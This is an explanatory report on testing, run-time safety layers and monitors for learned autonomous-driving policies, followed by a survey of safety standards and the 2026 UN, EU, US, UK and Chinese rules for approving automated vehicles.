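According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers fly a small number of scripted encounters, partly to validate the simulation tools that produce the large-scale results. They fly only encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart. Track tests can help validate simulators for cars in the same way. Liu and colleagues sent a Tesla towards a dummy car and a dummy child in ten cases, and it stopped or responded safely in all ten. Ten successes are still compatible with a failure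 rate of 26%. Engineers would learn more by using the tests to check a simulator, comparing predictions of the car's braking and stopping distance in each case with the measurements.

### Testing again after retraining

Retraining can change any of a network's parameters, so a policy that learns to leave parking spaces may get worse at merging. Engineers therefore have to rerun the scenarios that the policy failed before, search for new failures and estimate the crash rate again.

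A better average score does not replace testing for rare failures. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) compares two related planners on 25 scenes, with and without a vehicle that cuts in and brakes. The planner that did better in normal driving deteriorated more when this vehicle was present, often because it reacted too late to a cut-in with little room. The sample is small, but a comparison of average scores would have missed this problem.

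Differential stress testing can search directly for crashes that retraining introduced if it uses the previous version of the policy, instead of the planner, as the baseline.

Engineers may also be able to reuse hostile traffic from earlier tests. Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model in traffic they had trained against the first, and still obtained an accurate crash rate with about a thousandth of the usual runs. But traffic trained on the old policy's weaknesses may rarely produce the situations in which the new one fails. Drawing a tenth of all runs from ordinary traffic keeps each run's weight at or below 10. This limits how far a single unexpected crash can distort the estimate, but doesn't make such crashes easier to find.

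In *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, Du (2022) tested an imitation policy among nearby drivers who could each be cautious or aggressive, which gives 1,024 combinations for ten drivers. Du searched for the combination that produced the tightest traffic and the most accidents, then changed the speeds in the original demonstrations to show the desired behaviour and retrained the policy. The retrained policy was safer in both recorded and generated scenes.

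Engineers also need to keep some failures out of retraining. If a search finds 500 crashes, they might train on 400 and hold back 100 for testing. Those 100 only test the policy on the kinds of crash this search can find, so engineers have to estimate the crash rate from a new set of weighted runs.

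## What protects the vehicle when the policy errs on the road?

Testing won't find every failure, so vehicles also carry a run-time layer. This is software that examines each plan just before the vehicle follows it, and changes or rejects plans that look dangerous. An unsafe plan then causes harm only if the layer misses it:

residual rate = rate of unsafe proposals × share of them that the layer misses

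If the policy proposes something unsafe once in 1,000 hours and the safety layer misses 1% of these proposals, an unsafe proposal gets through once in 100,000 hours. Without the layer, the policy would have to make unsafe proposals a hundred times less often to be as safe.

The 1% is an average, and it can hide a weakness in dense traffic just as an average disagreement rate can. Suppose the layer misses half of the unsafe proposals there, because whatever misleads the policy also misleads the layer. If all the unsafe proposals come from dense traffic, the residual rate is 0.0005 per hour, or once in 2,000 hours. If only a tenth of them do, and the layer still misses 1% elsewhere, the rate is

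0.001 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000059 per hour

This is still about six times the original figure. A safety layer that misses 1% of unsafe proposals lets the policy make a hundred times as many as it could without the layer, for the same residual rate, but one that misses half lets it make only twice as many. The policy therefore has to make the fewest unsafe proposals in the situations where the layer misses the largest share of them.

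### Repairing the network's plan

PILOT, a 2020 system by Pulver and colleagues, repairs every plan its network produces. The slow planner it imitates first solves a simplified version of the problem to get a rough trajectory, which takes 0.70 seconds on average. It then refines that trajectory under the full constraints, which takes another 0.17 seconds. PILOT replaces the first step with a network that takes 0.02 seconds and keeps the second, which reduces the total from 0.87 seconds to 0.12.

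The second stage needs a sensible starting point because it searches only near that point. If there is a good path on each side of a parked van, it will tend to find the one closer to where it started.

Pulver and colleagues tested PILOT on 1,000 planning problems in a CARLA town it had not trained in. On the 962 that both PILOT and the planner solved, their average costs were 0.58 and 0.57. Without the repair, the network's plans broke the constraints more often. They were worst at satisfying the model of how a car moves, perhaps because the training loss compares only positions.

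The network mostly saves time. The optimiser solved 96.8% of the problems when it started from the network's plan, and 95.3% when it started from a guess that the car would hold its speed. Starting from the guess took about a quarter of a second longer.

Repairing the network's plan with an optimiser changes how closely the network has to match the planner. The optimiser can remove a 30-centimetre error, but if the plan passes a lorry on the wrong side, the optimiser may fail to move it to the correct side. The optimiser also relies on the predicted paths of other road users, so the repaired plan may still be unsafe if a prediction is wrong.

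### When the repair fails

The 96.8% refers to problems the planner could solve, so the repair failed on about 3% of them. PILOT can make about eight plans a second, so evenly spread failures would occur roughly every four seconds, though they probably cluster in difficult scenes. On an easier set of problems, with at most three stationary vehicles on a straight road, the optimiser succeeded 99.4% of the time.

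Pulver and colleagues don't describe what the vehicle should do when the optimiser finds no solution. It could keep following its last accepted plan, which may reach eight seconds ahead, although the predictions behind that plan soon go out of date. It could also restart the optimiser from a different initial guess, such as steady braking.

A third option is to run the original planner, which solved 99.2% of the problems, but this works only if the vehicle has something safe to do while it waits. The planner took 0.87 seconds on average. In that time, a car at 36 km/h, the highest speed allowed in these tests, travels almost nine metres. The standard deviation was 1.31 seconds, so some plans took much longer. The vehicle can follow the last accepted plan while it waits on an open road, but in a dense merge the gap may close before the planner finishes.

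Engineers could instead run the planner continuously in the background and keep its latest plan in reserve, as long as the vehicle rechecks that plan against current traffic before using it. But a planner that takes five seconds, like Diffusion-ES, is too slow even for this in busy traffic. A privileged planner can't be a fallback because it needs information the vehicle doesn't have, and a large teacher model may not fit on the vehicle's computer.

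If the planner can run as fast as the policy, the vehicle could compare their actions at every step and reject any policy action that differs from the planner's by more than the tolerated error. However, a planner that fast could drive the vehicle itself, which would leave little reason to use the policy.

### Checking the plan and replacing it

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer that changes the policy's plan only if the plan fails a check. The policy learned from 300 hours of human driving, but the same layer could also check a policy that learned from a planner.

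The layer rejects a plan that exceeds the vehicle's physical limits, breaks a traffic rule, leaves the road or brings the vehicle too close to another road user's predicted position. It then generates alternatives that follow the lane while keeping a set speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and picks the acceptable one closest to the policy's original plan.

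In closed-loop simulation, the numbers of events per 1,000 miles were as follows.

| Event | Policy alone | Policy with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95%. If each remaining collision began with an unsafe plan that the layer accepted, the layer missed about 5% of unsafe plans, five times the share in the example above. The system still had a collision about every 217 miles, counting any pass within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the road.

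The layer also made the policy's accuracy matter less. Increasing the training data from 5 to 300 hours cut the policy's average position error four seconds ahead from 2.52 metres to 1.18. Policies trained on more data had fewer collisions when driving without the layer, but with it, collisions were close to zero for every policy. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that even immature policies can be safe to deploy this way. That seems too optimistic, since a worse policy presumably triggers the fallback more often, and the vehicle then depends on a handful of simple manoeuvres.

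Even with the best policy, the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, or almost five minutes per hour, over more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. Because it drives this much, the fallback needs as much testing as the policy.

Vitelli and colleagues explain that the layer missed some failures mostly because it didn't limit how close the car could get to lane boundaries and didn't fully allow for uncertainty in its predictions of other road users. In one simulated case, it accepted a plan that took the car close to the oncoming lane. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. Unlike the aircraft safety nets, which store a correction for every known error, a layer like this must detect each dangerous situation as it develops.

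### When the policy and the layer make the same mistake

A safety layer that relies on the policy's own view of the road will share some of its errors. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a layer for VAD, the Bench2Drive policy that copies the privileged planner Think2Drive. The layer uses an optimiser to improve VAD's three-second plan and several alternatives, such as braking or moving sideways. It then discards any plan that comes within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position and picks the best of the rest.

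Those predictions come from VAD. If VAD overlooks a cyclist, the layer has no cyclist to avoid.

Over 220 routes, the layer reduced collisions from 117 to 97. The vehicle also got further along its routes, so collisions per kilometre fell by more, from 8.19 to 5.62, or 31%. SafetyNet, which used a separate prediction module, achieved a 95% reduction. The two tests differ in too many ways to prove that shared predictions explain the gap, but one would expect a smaller reduction if the policy and the layer often fail together.

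Hu and colleagues added one protection that doesn't depend on VAD's predictions. A forward radar measures the distance d to the nearest object that the vehicle is closing on, and limits the speed v so that

0.4v + v²/8 ≤ d − 2

The first term is the distance covered during a 0.4-second reaction time, and the second is the braking distance at 4 metres per second squared. With an object 20 metres ahead, the limit is about 10.5 metres per second, or 38 km/h. On 36 routes, removing the radar limit and the braking rules that go with it raised collisions from 10 to 16. Removing the check against predicted positions raised them to 17.

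The system is still too slow for a car. VAD and the layer together take about 230 milliseconds per step, and driving at 20 steps a second allows only 50.

Engineers can measure how often a safety layer misses unsafe plans by running it on the failures they found in simulation. If they collect 300 independent unsafe plans from dense traffic and the layer catches all of them, the rule of three puts its miss rate in those conditions below 1%, with about 95% confidence. But the simulation must include realistic perception errors to reveal cases where the policy and the layer both overlook the same cyclist.

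### Two driving systems and an arbiter

Another way to reduce shared mistakes is to run a second, differently built driving system alongside the policy. In DRIVE AV, the software NVIDIA developed for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned system does the main driving while a conventional "safety stack" runs in parallel. According to Nikkei Business, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun told the September 2026 summit that both systems produce trajectories, and an arbitration layer evaluates them in real time and selects one.

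Even a perfect arbiter cannot help when both trajectories are unsafe. Suppose the learned system makes 0.001 unsafe proposals per hour, and the conventional system has no safe alternative in 10% of those cases. The residual rate is then at least 0.0001 per hour, ten times the rate for a single system whose safety layer misses 1% of unsafe proposals. An imperfect arbiter can also reject a safe trajectory in favour of an unsafe one.

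The two systems are less likely to fail together if they use different sensors, or at least interpret the sensor data separately. Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor Nikkei Business specifies how much the systems share or how often both are wrong at the same time.

In the CLA, the last fallback is the driver, who must supervise the car's Level 2 automation at all times. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system has to detect failures and return control to the driver. At Levels 3 and 4, where the vehicle can drive without constant supervision, the system has to keep operating safely until the vehicle reaches a minimal-risk condition, such as being stopped at the side of the road.

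### Correcting the policy only where it can recover

Replacing a plan may avoid a crash but leave the vehicle in a position that the policy can't handle either. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, try to bring the vehicle back to situations in which the policy drives safely. In a situation s, the vehicle follows

π′(s) = π(s) + g(s)·δ(s)

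where π is the original policy, δ is a learned correction, and g is a switch that is either 0 or 1. One network estimates how likely the original policy is to stay safe from s. Another estimates whether a correction could bring the vehicle back. The switch turns on when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, and turns off when the first rises above 0.9.

The original policy crashed or left the road in 244 of 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The corrections prevented 117 of these failures (48%) but caused 13 new ones in the 1,464 scenarios that the original policy had handled safely. Overall, failures fell by 43%, from 244 to 140.

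Guan and Li also tried retraining the whole policy on the same dangerous scenarios. This fixed almost as many failures, 111, but caused 593 new ones.

Those 13 new failures would matter much more on the road, because the test contained an unusually high share of dangerous scenarios, 14%. The corrections switched on in about 85 of the scenarios that the original policy handled safely, and roughly 15% of those 85 ended in failure. If the same rates applied elsewhere, the corrections would cause more failures than they prevented wherever the original policy failed in less than about 1.8% of scenarios. The rate of harmful corrections is probably lower in ordinary driving, but engineers would have to measure it.

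Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the vehicle safe after any disturbance from which it can recover. The proof assumes exact knowledge of which situations are safe and which are recoverable, but in practice the correction switches on based on estimates from two networks. The network that estimates safety takes the policy's own internal features as input, so it can miss the same dangers as the policy. In 17% of the scenarios where the original policy failed, the correction never switched on, either because the networks didn't detect the danger or because they estimated that the vehicle couldn't recover.

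### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also examine the policy's input and raise an alarm when it looks unlike the training data. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, do this for a robot arm that learned by imitation. The policy's own image network turns each camera image into a list of 128 numbers. After compressing these lists, the monitor computes their average μ and covariance matrix Σ over the training demonstrations. For a new image with the compressed list φ, it calculates

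distance = √((φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. In a car, a large distance might indicate snow or an unfamiliar vehicle.

However, Ahmed and Begum note that compounding errors can make an imitation policy fail even in situations like those in its training data. And if the policy's image network misses debris on the road, the 128 numbers may look normal.

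A monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data can raise false alarms in dense traffic. If dense scenes make up 0.5% of that data and the monitor flags the most unusual 1%, it could flag every dense scene, including those the policy handles well. Raising the threshold would stop these alarms but also let other unusual inputs through. Adding more dense scenes to the training data would make them less unusual, whether or not the policy learned to handle them.

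False alarms are a problem even for an accurate monitor. Suppose a policy mishandles one input in 10,000, and the monitor flags 99% of the mishandled inputs and 1% of the rest. About 99 of every 100 alarms are then false. At ten decisions a second, the vehicle would average one false alarm every ten seconds. It can't make an emergency stop each time, but it could slow down slightly and leave more room.

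According to its safety report, NVIDIA is exploring whether models that predict how a scene will develop could help separate anomalies that require a fail-safe response from those the vehicle can ignore.

Ahmed and Begum combine a score for unfamiliarity with scores for whether the object is in view and how well the arm could grip it, then train a network to predict the lowest combined score later in the run. They trained it on about 500 simulated runs per task, about 40% of which failed. This method targets failure more directly than unfamiliarity alone, but the training runs moved objects by at most 5 centimetres and turned them by at most 30 degrees. A driving monitor trained in the same way would need examples of failure in dense traffic.

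### When caution causes the crash

The residual-rate formula leaves out crashes that the layer itself causes. Including them gives

total rate = (unsafe proposals × share missed) + (interventions × chance that an intervention causes a crash)

With the original figures, missed proposals cause 0.00001 crashes per hour. If the layer also brakes hard once every ten hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops causes a crash, its interventions would cause 0.0001 crashes per hour, ten times as many.

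Hard braking is riskiest in dense traffic because there is little room behind the vehicle. Suppose two cars are travelling at 36 km/h, 8 metres apart. The front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. The rear car travels 10 metres before it starts braking, so the 8-metre gap is too short and it hits the front car. If the front car brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead, and the rear car still brakes at 6 after one second, the gap never falls below 5 metres. A safety layer therefore has to consider the traffic behind before choosing an emergency stop, and brake more gently when there is enough room ahead.

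More cautious predictions have a drawback too, because they rule out more plans. When Hu and colleagues checked plans against every predicted movement with a probability of at least 10%, instead of only the most likely one for each road user, the share of moments with no acceptable plan rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. When their layer finds no acceptable plan, the vehicle follows the centre of its route at its current speed, subject to the radar limit. That may be reasonable in a clear lane, but in dense traffic it could lead to the conflict that the layer was meant to prevent.

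A very cautious vehicle can also look safer than it is. When Hu and colleagues removed the reward for making progress, collisions on the 36 routes fell from 10 to 2, but the vehicle completed 15 routes instead of 22. They point out that a vehicle that stalls may never reach the hazard.

Sometimes the safe response is to speed up. In one of Guan and Li's scenarios, a car is slowing for a red light when another vehicle approaches from the side and stops to let it pass. The car keeps slowing, the other vehicle sets off again, and they collide even though the car brakes harder. With the corrections, the car instead speeds up briefly from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second and passes with 53 centimetres to spare. The other vehicle followed its recorded path and couldn't react, so a real driver might have avoided the crash anyway. But a fallback that could only brake would probably have failed, and one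 that strictly enforced traffic rules might have stopped the car from accelerating towards a red light.

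## What do standards and regulators require?

Engineers use industry standards and vehicle regulations to decide how much risk from a learned policy is acceptable. The main ones apply to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and they mostly leave the manufacturer to propose a safety target and argue that the vehicle meets it. None of them sets a maximum disagreement rate between a policy and its planner.

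For example, a car is joining slow, closely spaced traffic from a slip road at 36 km/h when a driver in the next lane speeds up and closes the gap. The car has 14 metres to stop. The planner would react after 0.2 seconds, brake at 6 metres per second squared and stop within about 10 metres. The policy brakes equally hard but half a second later, so the car needs about 15 metres and is still travelling at 14 km/h when it reaches the other car's path.

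### A late yield under five standards

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. The late yield is a malfunction if it happened because a memory error corrupted the network's parameters or because another program kept the computer busy for half a second. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation occurs and whether a person could still prevent the harm. Together the ratings give a level from A to D, and the standard requires more rigorous development at higher levels. If the car merges on almost every drive and has no driver who could intervene, a late yield would be level B if it could cause only light injuries and level D if it could kill.

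But a network can also yield late because it learned to, even when its parameters are intact and its computer runs on time. ISO 26262 does little to address this case because nothing has malfunctioned.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a function has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, and keep looking for unknown ones until they can argue that little risk remains. The late yield starts out as an unknown hazardous scenario. Once a method such as adaptive stress testing finds it, engineers can add dense merges to the training data, make the planner leave more room, or exclude such merges from the ODD.

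Nobody can count unknown scenarios directly, so the manufacturer chooses an acceptable level of risk and derives a test target from it. If it accepts one collision per 100,000 dense merges, the rule of three gives a target of about 300,000 independent merges without a collision. A target in kilometres of ordinary driving would be much weaker, because the test might include hardly any dense merges. The standard allows either kind of target, so an assessor should check which the manufacturer chose.

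ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both of these standards to AI components. It calls for requirements, checks and records for training data, much as the older standards do for hardware and code. For the merge, a developer would specify how many dense merges the data must contain, and with what gaps and speeds, then verify that the data contains them. For a policy that copies a planner, the checks should include the planner's driving, because a planner that brakes late produces wrong labels.

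UL 4600, an American standard that reached its third edition in 2023, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to cover. It has long lists of topics that the developer must either address or justify leaving out, but it sets no pass mark. It also requires developers to measure whether the assumptions in the safety case hold in use. If the case assumes that the car's merges rarely force the driver behind to brake hard, for example, the developer should count how often this happens.

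ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, it covers design, testing and the period after release, but exempts systems already in use or under development when it was published. It is unclear how that exemption would apply to a policy that a developer started before then but has retrained many times since.

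Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a regulator or a customer insists on them.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. The rules are in two parallel documents because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the European Union, where an authority must approve each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

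Regulation 185 is not in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. The global technical regulation has no legal effect in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

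Both documents apply only to systems that perform the entire driving task. They don't cover Level 2 systems, which the driver has to supervise, such as the one in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

The new rules contain few fixed tests. In meeting records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on pass/fail criteria. The performance requirements are general. According to Sidley's summary of the draft, one is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

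For the late yield, the process would start with the ODD, which the manufacturer must describe. If it includes motorway slip roads at rush hour, the safety case must cover dense merges. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of responsibilities and procedures that covers the vehicle from development to the end of its use, with regular internal and external audits. For a learned policy, auditors could reasonably ask who checks the planner's labels and who decides that a retrained network is ready.

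The evidence must combine results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible and explain the tools' limits. According to draft guidance from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor can then run confirmatory tests, including simulated ones, inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. An assessor who doubts the evidence on dense merges could therefore test a merge that the manufacturer never tried.

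The guidance proposals are much vaguer about how many tests are enough. One suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, and notes that none of these is sufficient alone. Another, on tests of the fallback response, no longer refers to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and instead encourages the manufacturer to justify the number of scenarios. A manufacturer could do this with a proper calculation for each scenario type, but it could also try testing only a few merges and offering a plausible explanation.

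Merging also raises the opposite problem of excessive caution. The regulation forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal clarifies that normal interaction is acceptable even when other drivers have to adapt their speed, and gives on-ramps as an example. A policy may therefore make the driver behind slow down slightly, but a policy that waits indefinitely for a gap at the end of the on-ramp could break this rule.

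If the late yield causes a crash during testing, the guidance would require a root-cause analysis and evidence that the manufacturer has fixed any cause in the system. This is hard for a neural network, because engineers can't simply look up which of its millions of parameters govern merging. They can, however, replay the crash with the planner driving to find out whether the problem lies in the planner, the copying or the sensors. Manufacturers would therefore be wise to keep the planner working long after the policy has replaced it.

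After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Vehicles must also carry a device that records safety-related data so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the British government pointed out that some requirements in the text still have no matching assessment instructions, and vice versa.

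### As safe as a competent and careful driver

The closest the UN rules come to a general pass mark is a requirement that an automated system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a June consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, quotes this passage of the regulation.

Manufacturers can largely choose how to measure this. A July 2026 proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the careful driver as a general concept that applies to any technology. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept. They can compare the system with a model of a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both, and the guidance doesn't treat either as better.

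The choice of benchmark can decide whether the late yield is acceptable. A reference driver who reacts after one second and then brakes as hard as the car does would need about 18 metres to stop, and would reach the other car's path at 26 km/h, compared with 14 km/h for the policy. By this measure the policy does better than a careful human, even though it has a collision that the planner would have avoided.

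A behavioural description could lead to the opposite conclusion. A careful driver at the end of a slip road watches the car behind the gap, notices it speeding up, and eases off before needing to brake hard. A policy that keeps its speed until the gap has nearly closed doesn't drive like that, however quickly it then reacts. The behavioural description seems better suited to dense merges, where most of the skill lies in avoiding the emergency, but it is harder to quantify.

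Under either approach, the policy can differ from the planner and still pass. A planner in a simulator may react faster than any person, but the law doesn't require the policy to react as fast.

The Department for Transport argues that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. The department cites Waymo's figure of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, but only as evidence that the cars are safer than an average driver. Crash statistics are a poor guide to whether a car meets the higher standard because nobody keeps separate figures for careful drivers, so a manufacturer has to use a model or adjust the general figures.

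Many people want a stricter standard. When an earlier British government proposed the careful-driver benchmark, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a stricter one and others because they doubted that automated vehicles could meet it. In response to a later call for evidence, companies said that nobody has defined a higher standard that engineers could measure. In its feedback on draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) suggested a higher standard that would require manufacturers to beat recent accident figures for the same kind of service in the same area. This would at least stop a manufacturer from comparing a slow parking system with decades-old national averages that include motorways.

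### Neural networks and software updates

Regulation 185 doesn't favour or forbid any technology, according to *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026). A learned policy therefore has to meet the same requirements as a planner made of hand-written rules.

Japan has asked whether that is enough for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. In an October 2026 paper, it said it is difficult to see why such a system made a decision, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. It proposed that countries agree on the problems before considering changes to the rules. A Japanese summary of replies from governments and companies, also on GlobalAutoRegs, reports a common view that Regulation 185 generally works for end-to-end systems and that they shouldn't be a special case. Respondents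 agreed, however, that explaining decisions and finding root causes are important.

A new working group is to take up these questions in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft changes. Its topics include end-to-end AI and software updates, particularly how large a change must be to matter for approval.

Updates are a pressing issue for learned policies because retraining can change every parameter at once. In 2022, the UN working party on automated vehicles took the view that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects something the original approval covered, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). UN Regulation 156 separately governs how manufacturers manage and document software updates.

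In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators audit a manufacturer's "AI management system", which covers its data, training, testing, change control and monitoring. Regulators would then not have to reapprove each new version of the model.

Approving a manufacturer's development process instead of each version of its policy would save a lot of work, and a company that updates its policy every few weeks could hardly wait for a full approval each time. But a good process doesn't guarantee a good network, and Guan and Li found that retraining can cause more failures than it fixes. If regulators stop approving each version, they should at least require the manufacturer to repeat the tests for rare situations on each new version and keep the results for inspection.

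Responsibility is also hard to divide when a carmaker buys its driving software from a supplier. Britain and its approval agency are considering whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. The supplier could then undergo one audit instead of one for every car model. In their paper, they warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If the software imitates a planner, the carmaker might never see the planner, the training data or the list of situations where the software and the planner disagree.

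### The EU, the United States, Britain and China

The EU had approval rules for automated vehicles four years before the UN did. Regulation 2022/1426 requires a safety management system, as Regulation 185 does, but is more specific about tests. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it sets parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios, criteria for judging the manufacturer's simulation results, and the data that manufacturers must report once vehicles are in use. A manufacturer is therefore less likely to overlook a merge in an EU assessment.

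The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) how the UN text could enter American law. Each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the text, or give notice that it can't. The law firm Sidley considers adoption very unlikely. One obstacle is that American law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a requirement to present a convincing safety case is neither.

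NHTSA relies on voluntary guidance, crash reports, and its power to order recalls. In July 2026 it began updating the guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and testing. It is taking comments until July 2027. It has also asked to renew for three years its requirement to report crashes involving automated systems, in a form it describes as less burdensome and more focused on safety-critical information. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's powers and replace state rules with a federal framework.

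For now, states decide who may operate driverless cars. California, one of the stricter states, requires a company to get one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to deploy its vehicles. The company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 state law lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Suspending a permit is easier than recalling a vehicle design, so a company can lose its right to operate in California without breaking any federal standard.

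Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national decision to the international approval. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed or adapted it to drive itself and it can do so safely and legally. The transport secretary decides this with the help of a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft in the June 2026 consultation. The Act requires the principles to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for better road safety overall. Every year, the transport secretary must assess how well the vehicles on the road have performed against the principles.

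China helped draft the UN rules, and its own mandatory standard was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). The standard sets more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems than the UN rules do, and adds uniform test scenarios to the UN's mix of methods. Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, said in Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026) that the standard should take effect in July 2027 and will legally require monitoring and reporting after release.

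An authority can compare manufacturers' driving policies more easily when all are tested on the same scenarios than when each company writes its own tests. But developers can tune a system to known scenarios, as may have happened with the LEAD planner and the original Bench2Drive routes. An official merging test with fixed scenarios would therefore need new variations of them.

### The numbers that do exist

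A few standards and regulations contain numerical limits, but for things other than the gap between policy and planner.

| Document | Number | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 10⁻⁸ per hour, a suggested target | Dangerous random hardware failures, for hazards at level D |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022 | 10⁻⁷ per hour, an indicative figure | Deaths |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | 13.6 metres at 36 km/h | Distance to the vehicle ahead |

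The hardware target doesn't apply to a network that runs correctly and makes a bad decision.

The EU figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour means one death in ten million hours of driving, though manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. Engineers can't convert this figure into a disagreement rate without knowing how often a disagreement with the planner leads to a death. At ten decisions a second, a policy makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a disagreement rate of 0.1% means 36 disagreements an hour. To stay within the EU figure, no more than one disagreement in 360 million could be fatal. A policy might meet that limit easily if nearly all its disagreements are small differences on empty roads, but not if many are late yields in dense traffic.

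Regulation 157 is older than Regulation 185 and covers a much simpler task, staying in a lane. Lexploria, a legal database, reproduces its formula for the minimum following distance:

distance = speed × minimum time gap

The time gap rises with speed, from 1.3 seconds at 30 km/h to 1.4 seconds at 40 km/h. At 36 km/h it is 1.36 seconds, which is a distance of 13.6 metres.

Engineers can derive a tolerated error from a rule like this. If the planner keeps 15 metres from the car ahead at that speed, the policy may end up as much as 1.4 metres closer and still comply. Engineers could then convert those 1.4 metres into a permitted error in acceleration, much as they would for a planner with tightened constraints. But the rule is practical only because lane keeping is so simple. In a dense merge, a car that had to keep 13.6 metres might never get in, and if it did, another driver would probably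 take the space in front of it. Where Regulation 157 sets no number, it also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard.

### How much uncertainty can approval leave to the road?

The most fundamental criticism of this approach is that regulators approve vehicles before anyone knows how safe they are. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) makes this criticism of EU Regulation 2022/1426. Officials can't fully inspect or verify an automated system in a laboratory, so the regulation limits where the vehicle may drive, tests its overall behaviour in scenarios, and moves much of the remaining verification to public roads and surveillance after sale. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public become subjects in an experiment with no clear end.

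The UN rules face the same objection because they depend even more on monitoring and on an argument that the manufacturer writes. A manufacturer that chooses its own benchmark, scenarios and number of tests has an incentive to choose ones it can pass. Audits and confirmatory tests are a check on this if the authority has enough expertise. Under mutual recognition, an authority with little experience could approve a vehicle that then drives in many other countries. British officials said at a January 2026 meeting that the regulation's competence requirements apply to the authority that grants an approval, not to the authorities that receive it.

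Regulators have a strong counterargument that some risks are too small to measure before release. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes 30 million hours without a death. A thousand test cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years, and the software would have changed many times by then. The Department for Transport adds that a stricter standard would delay any reduction in crashes that automated vehicles bring. The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, takes a middle position in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

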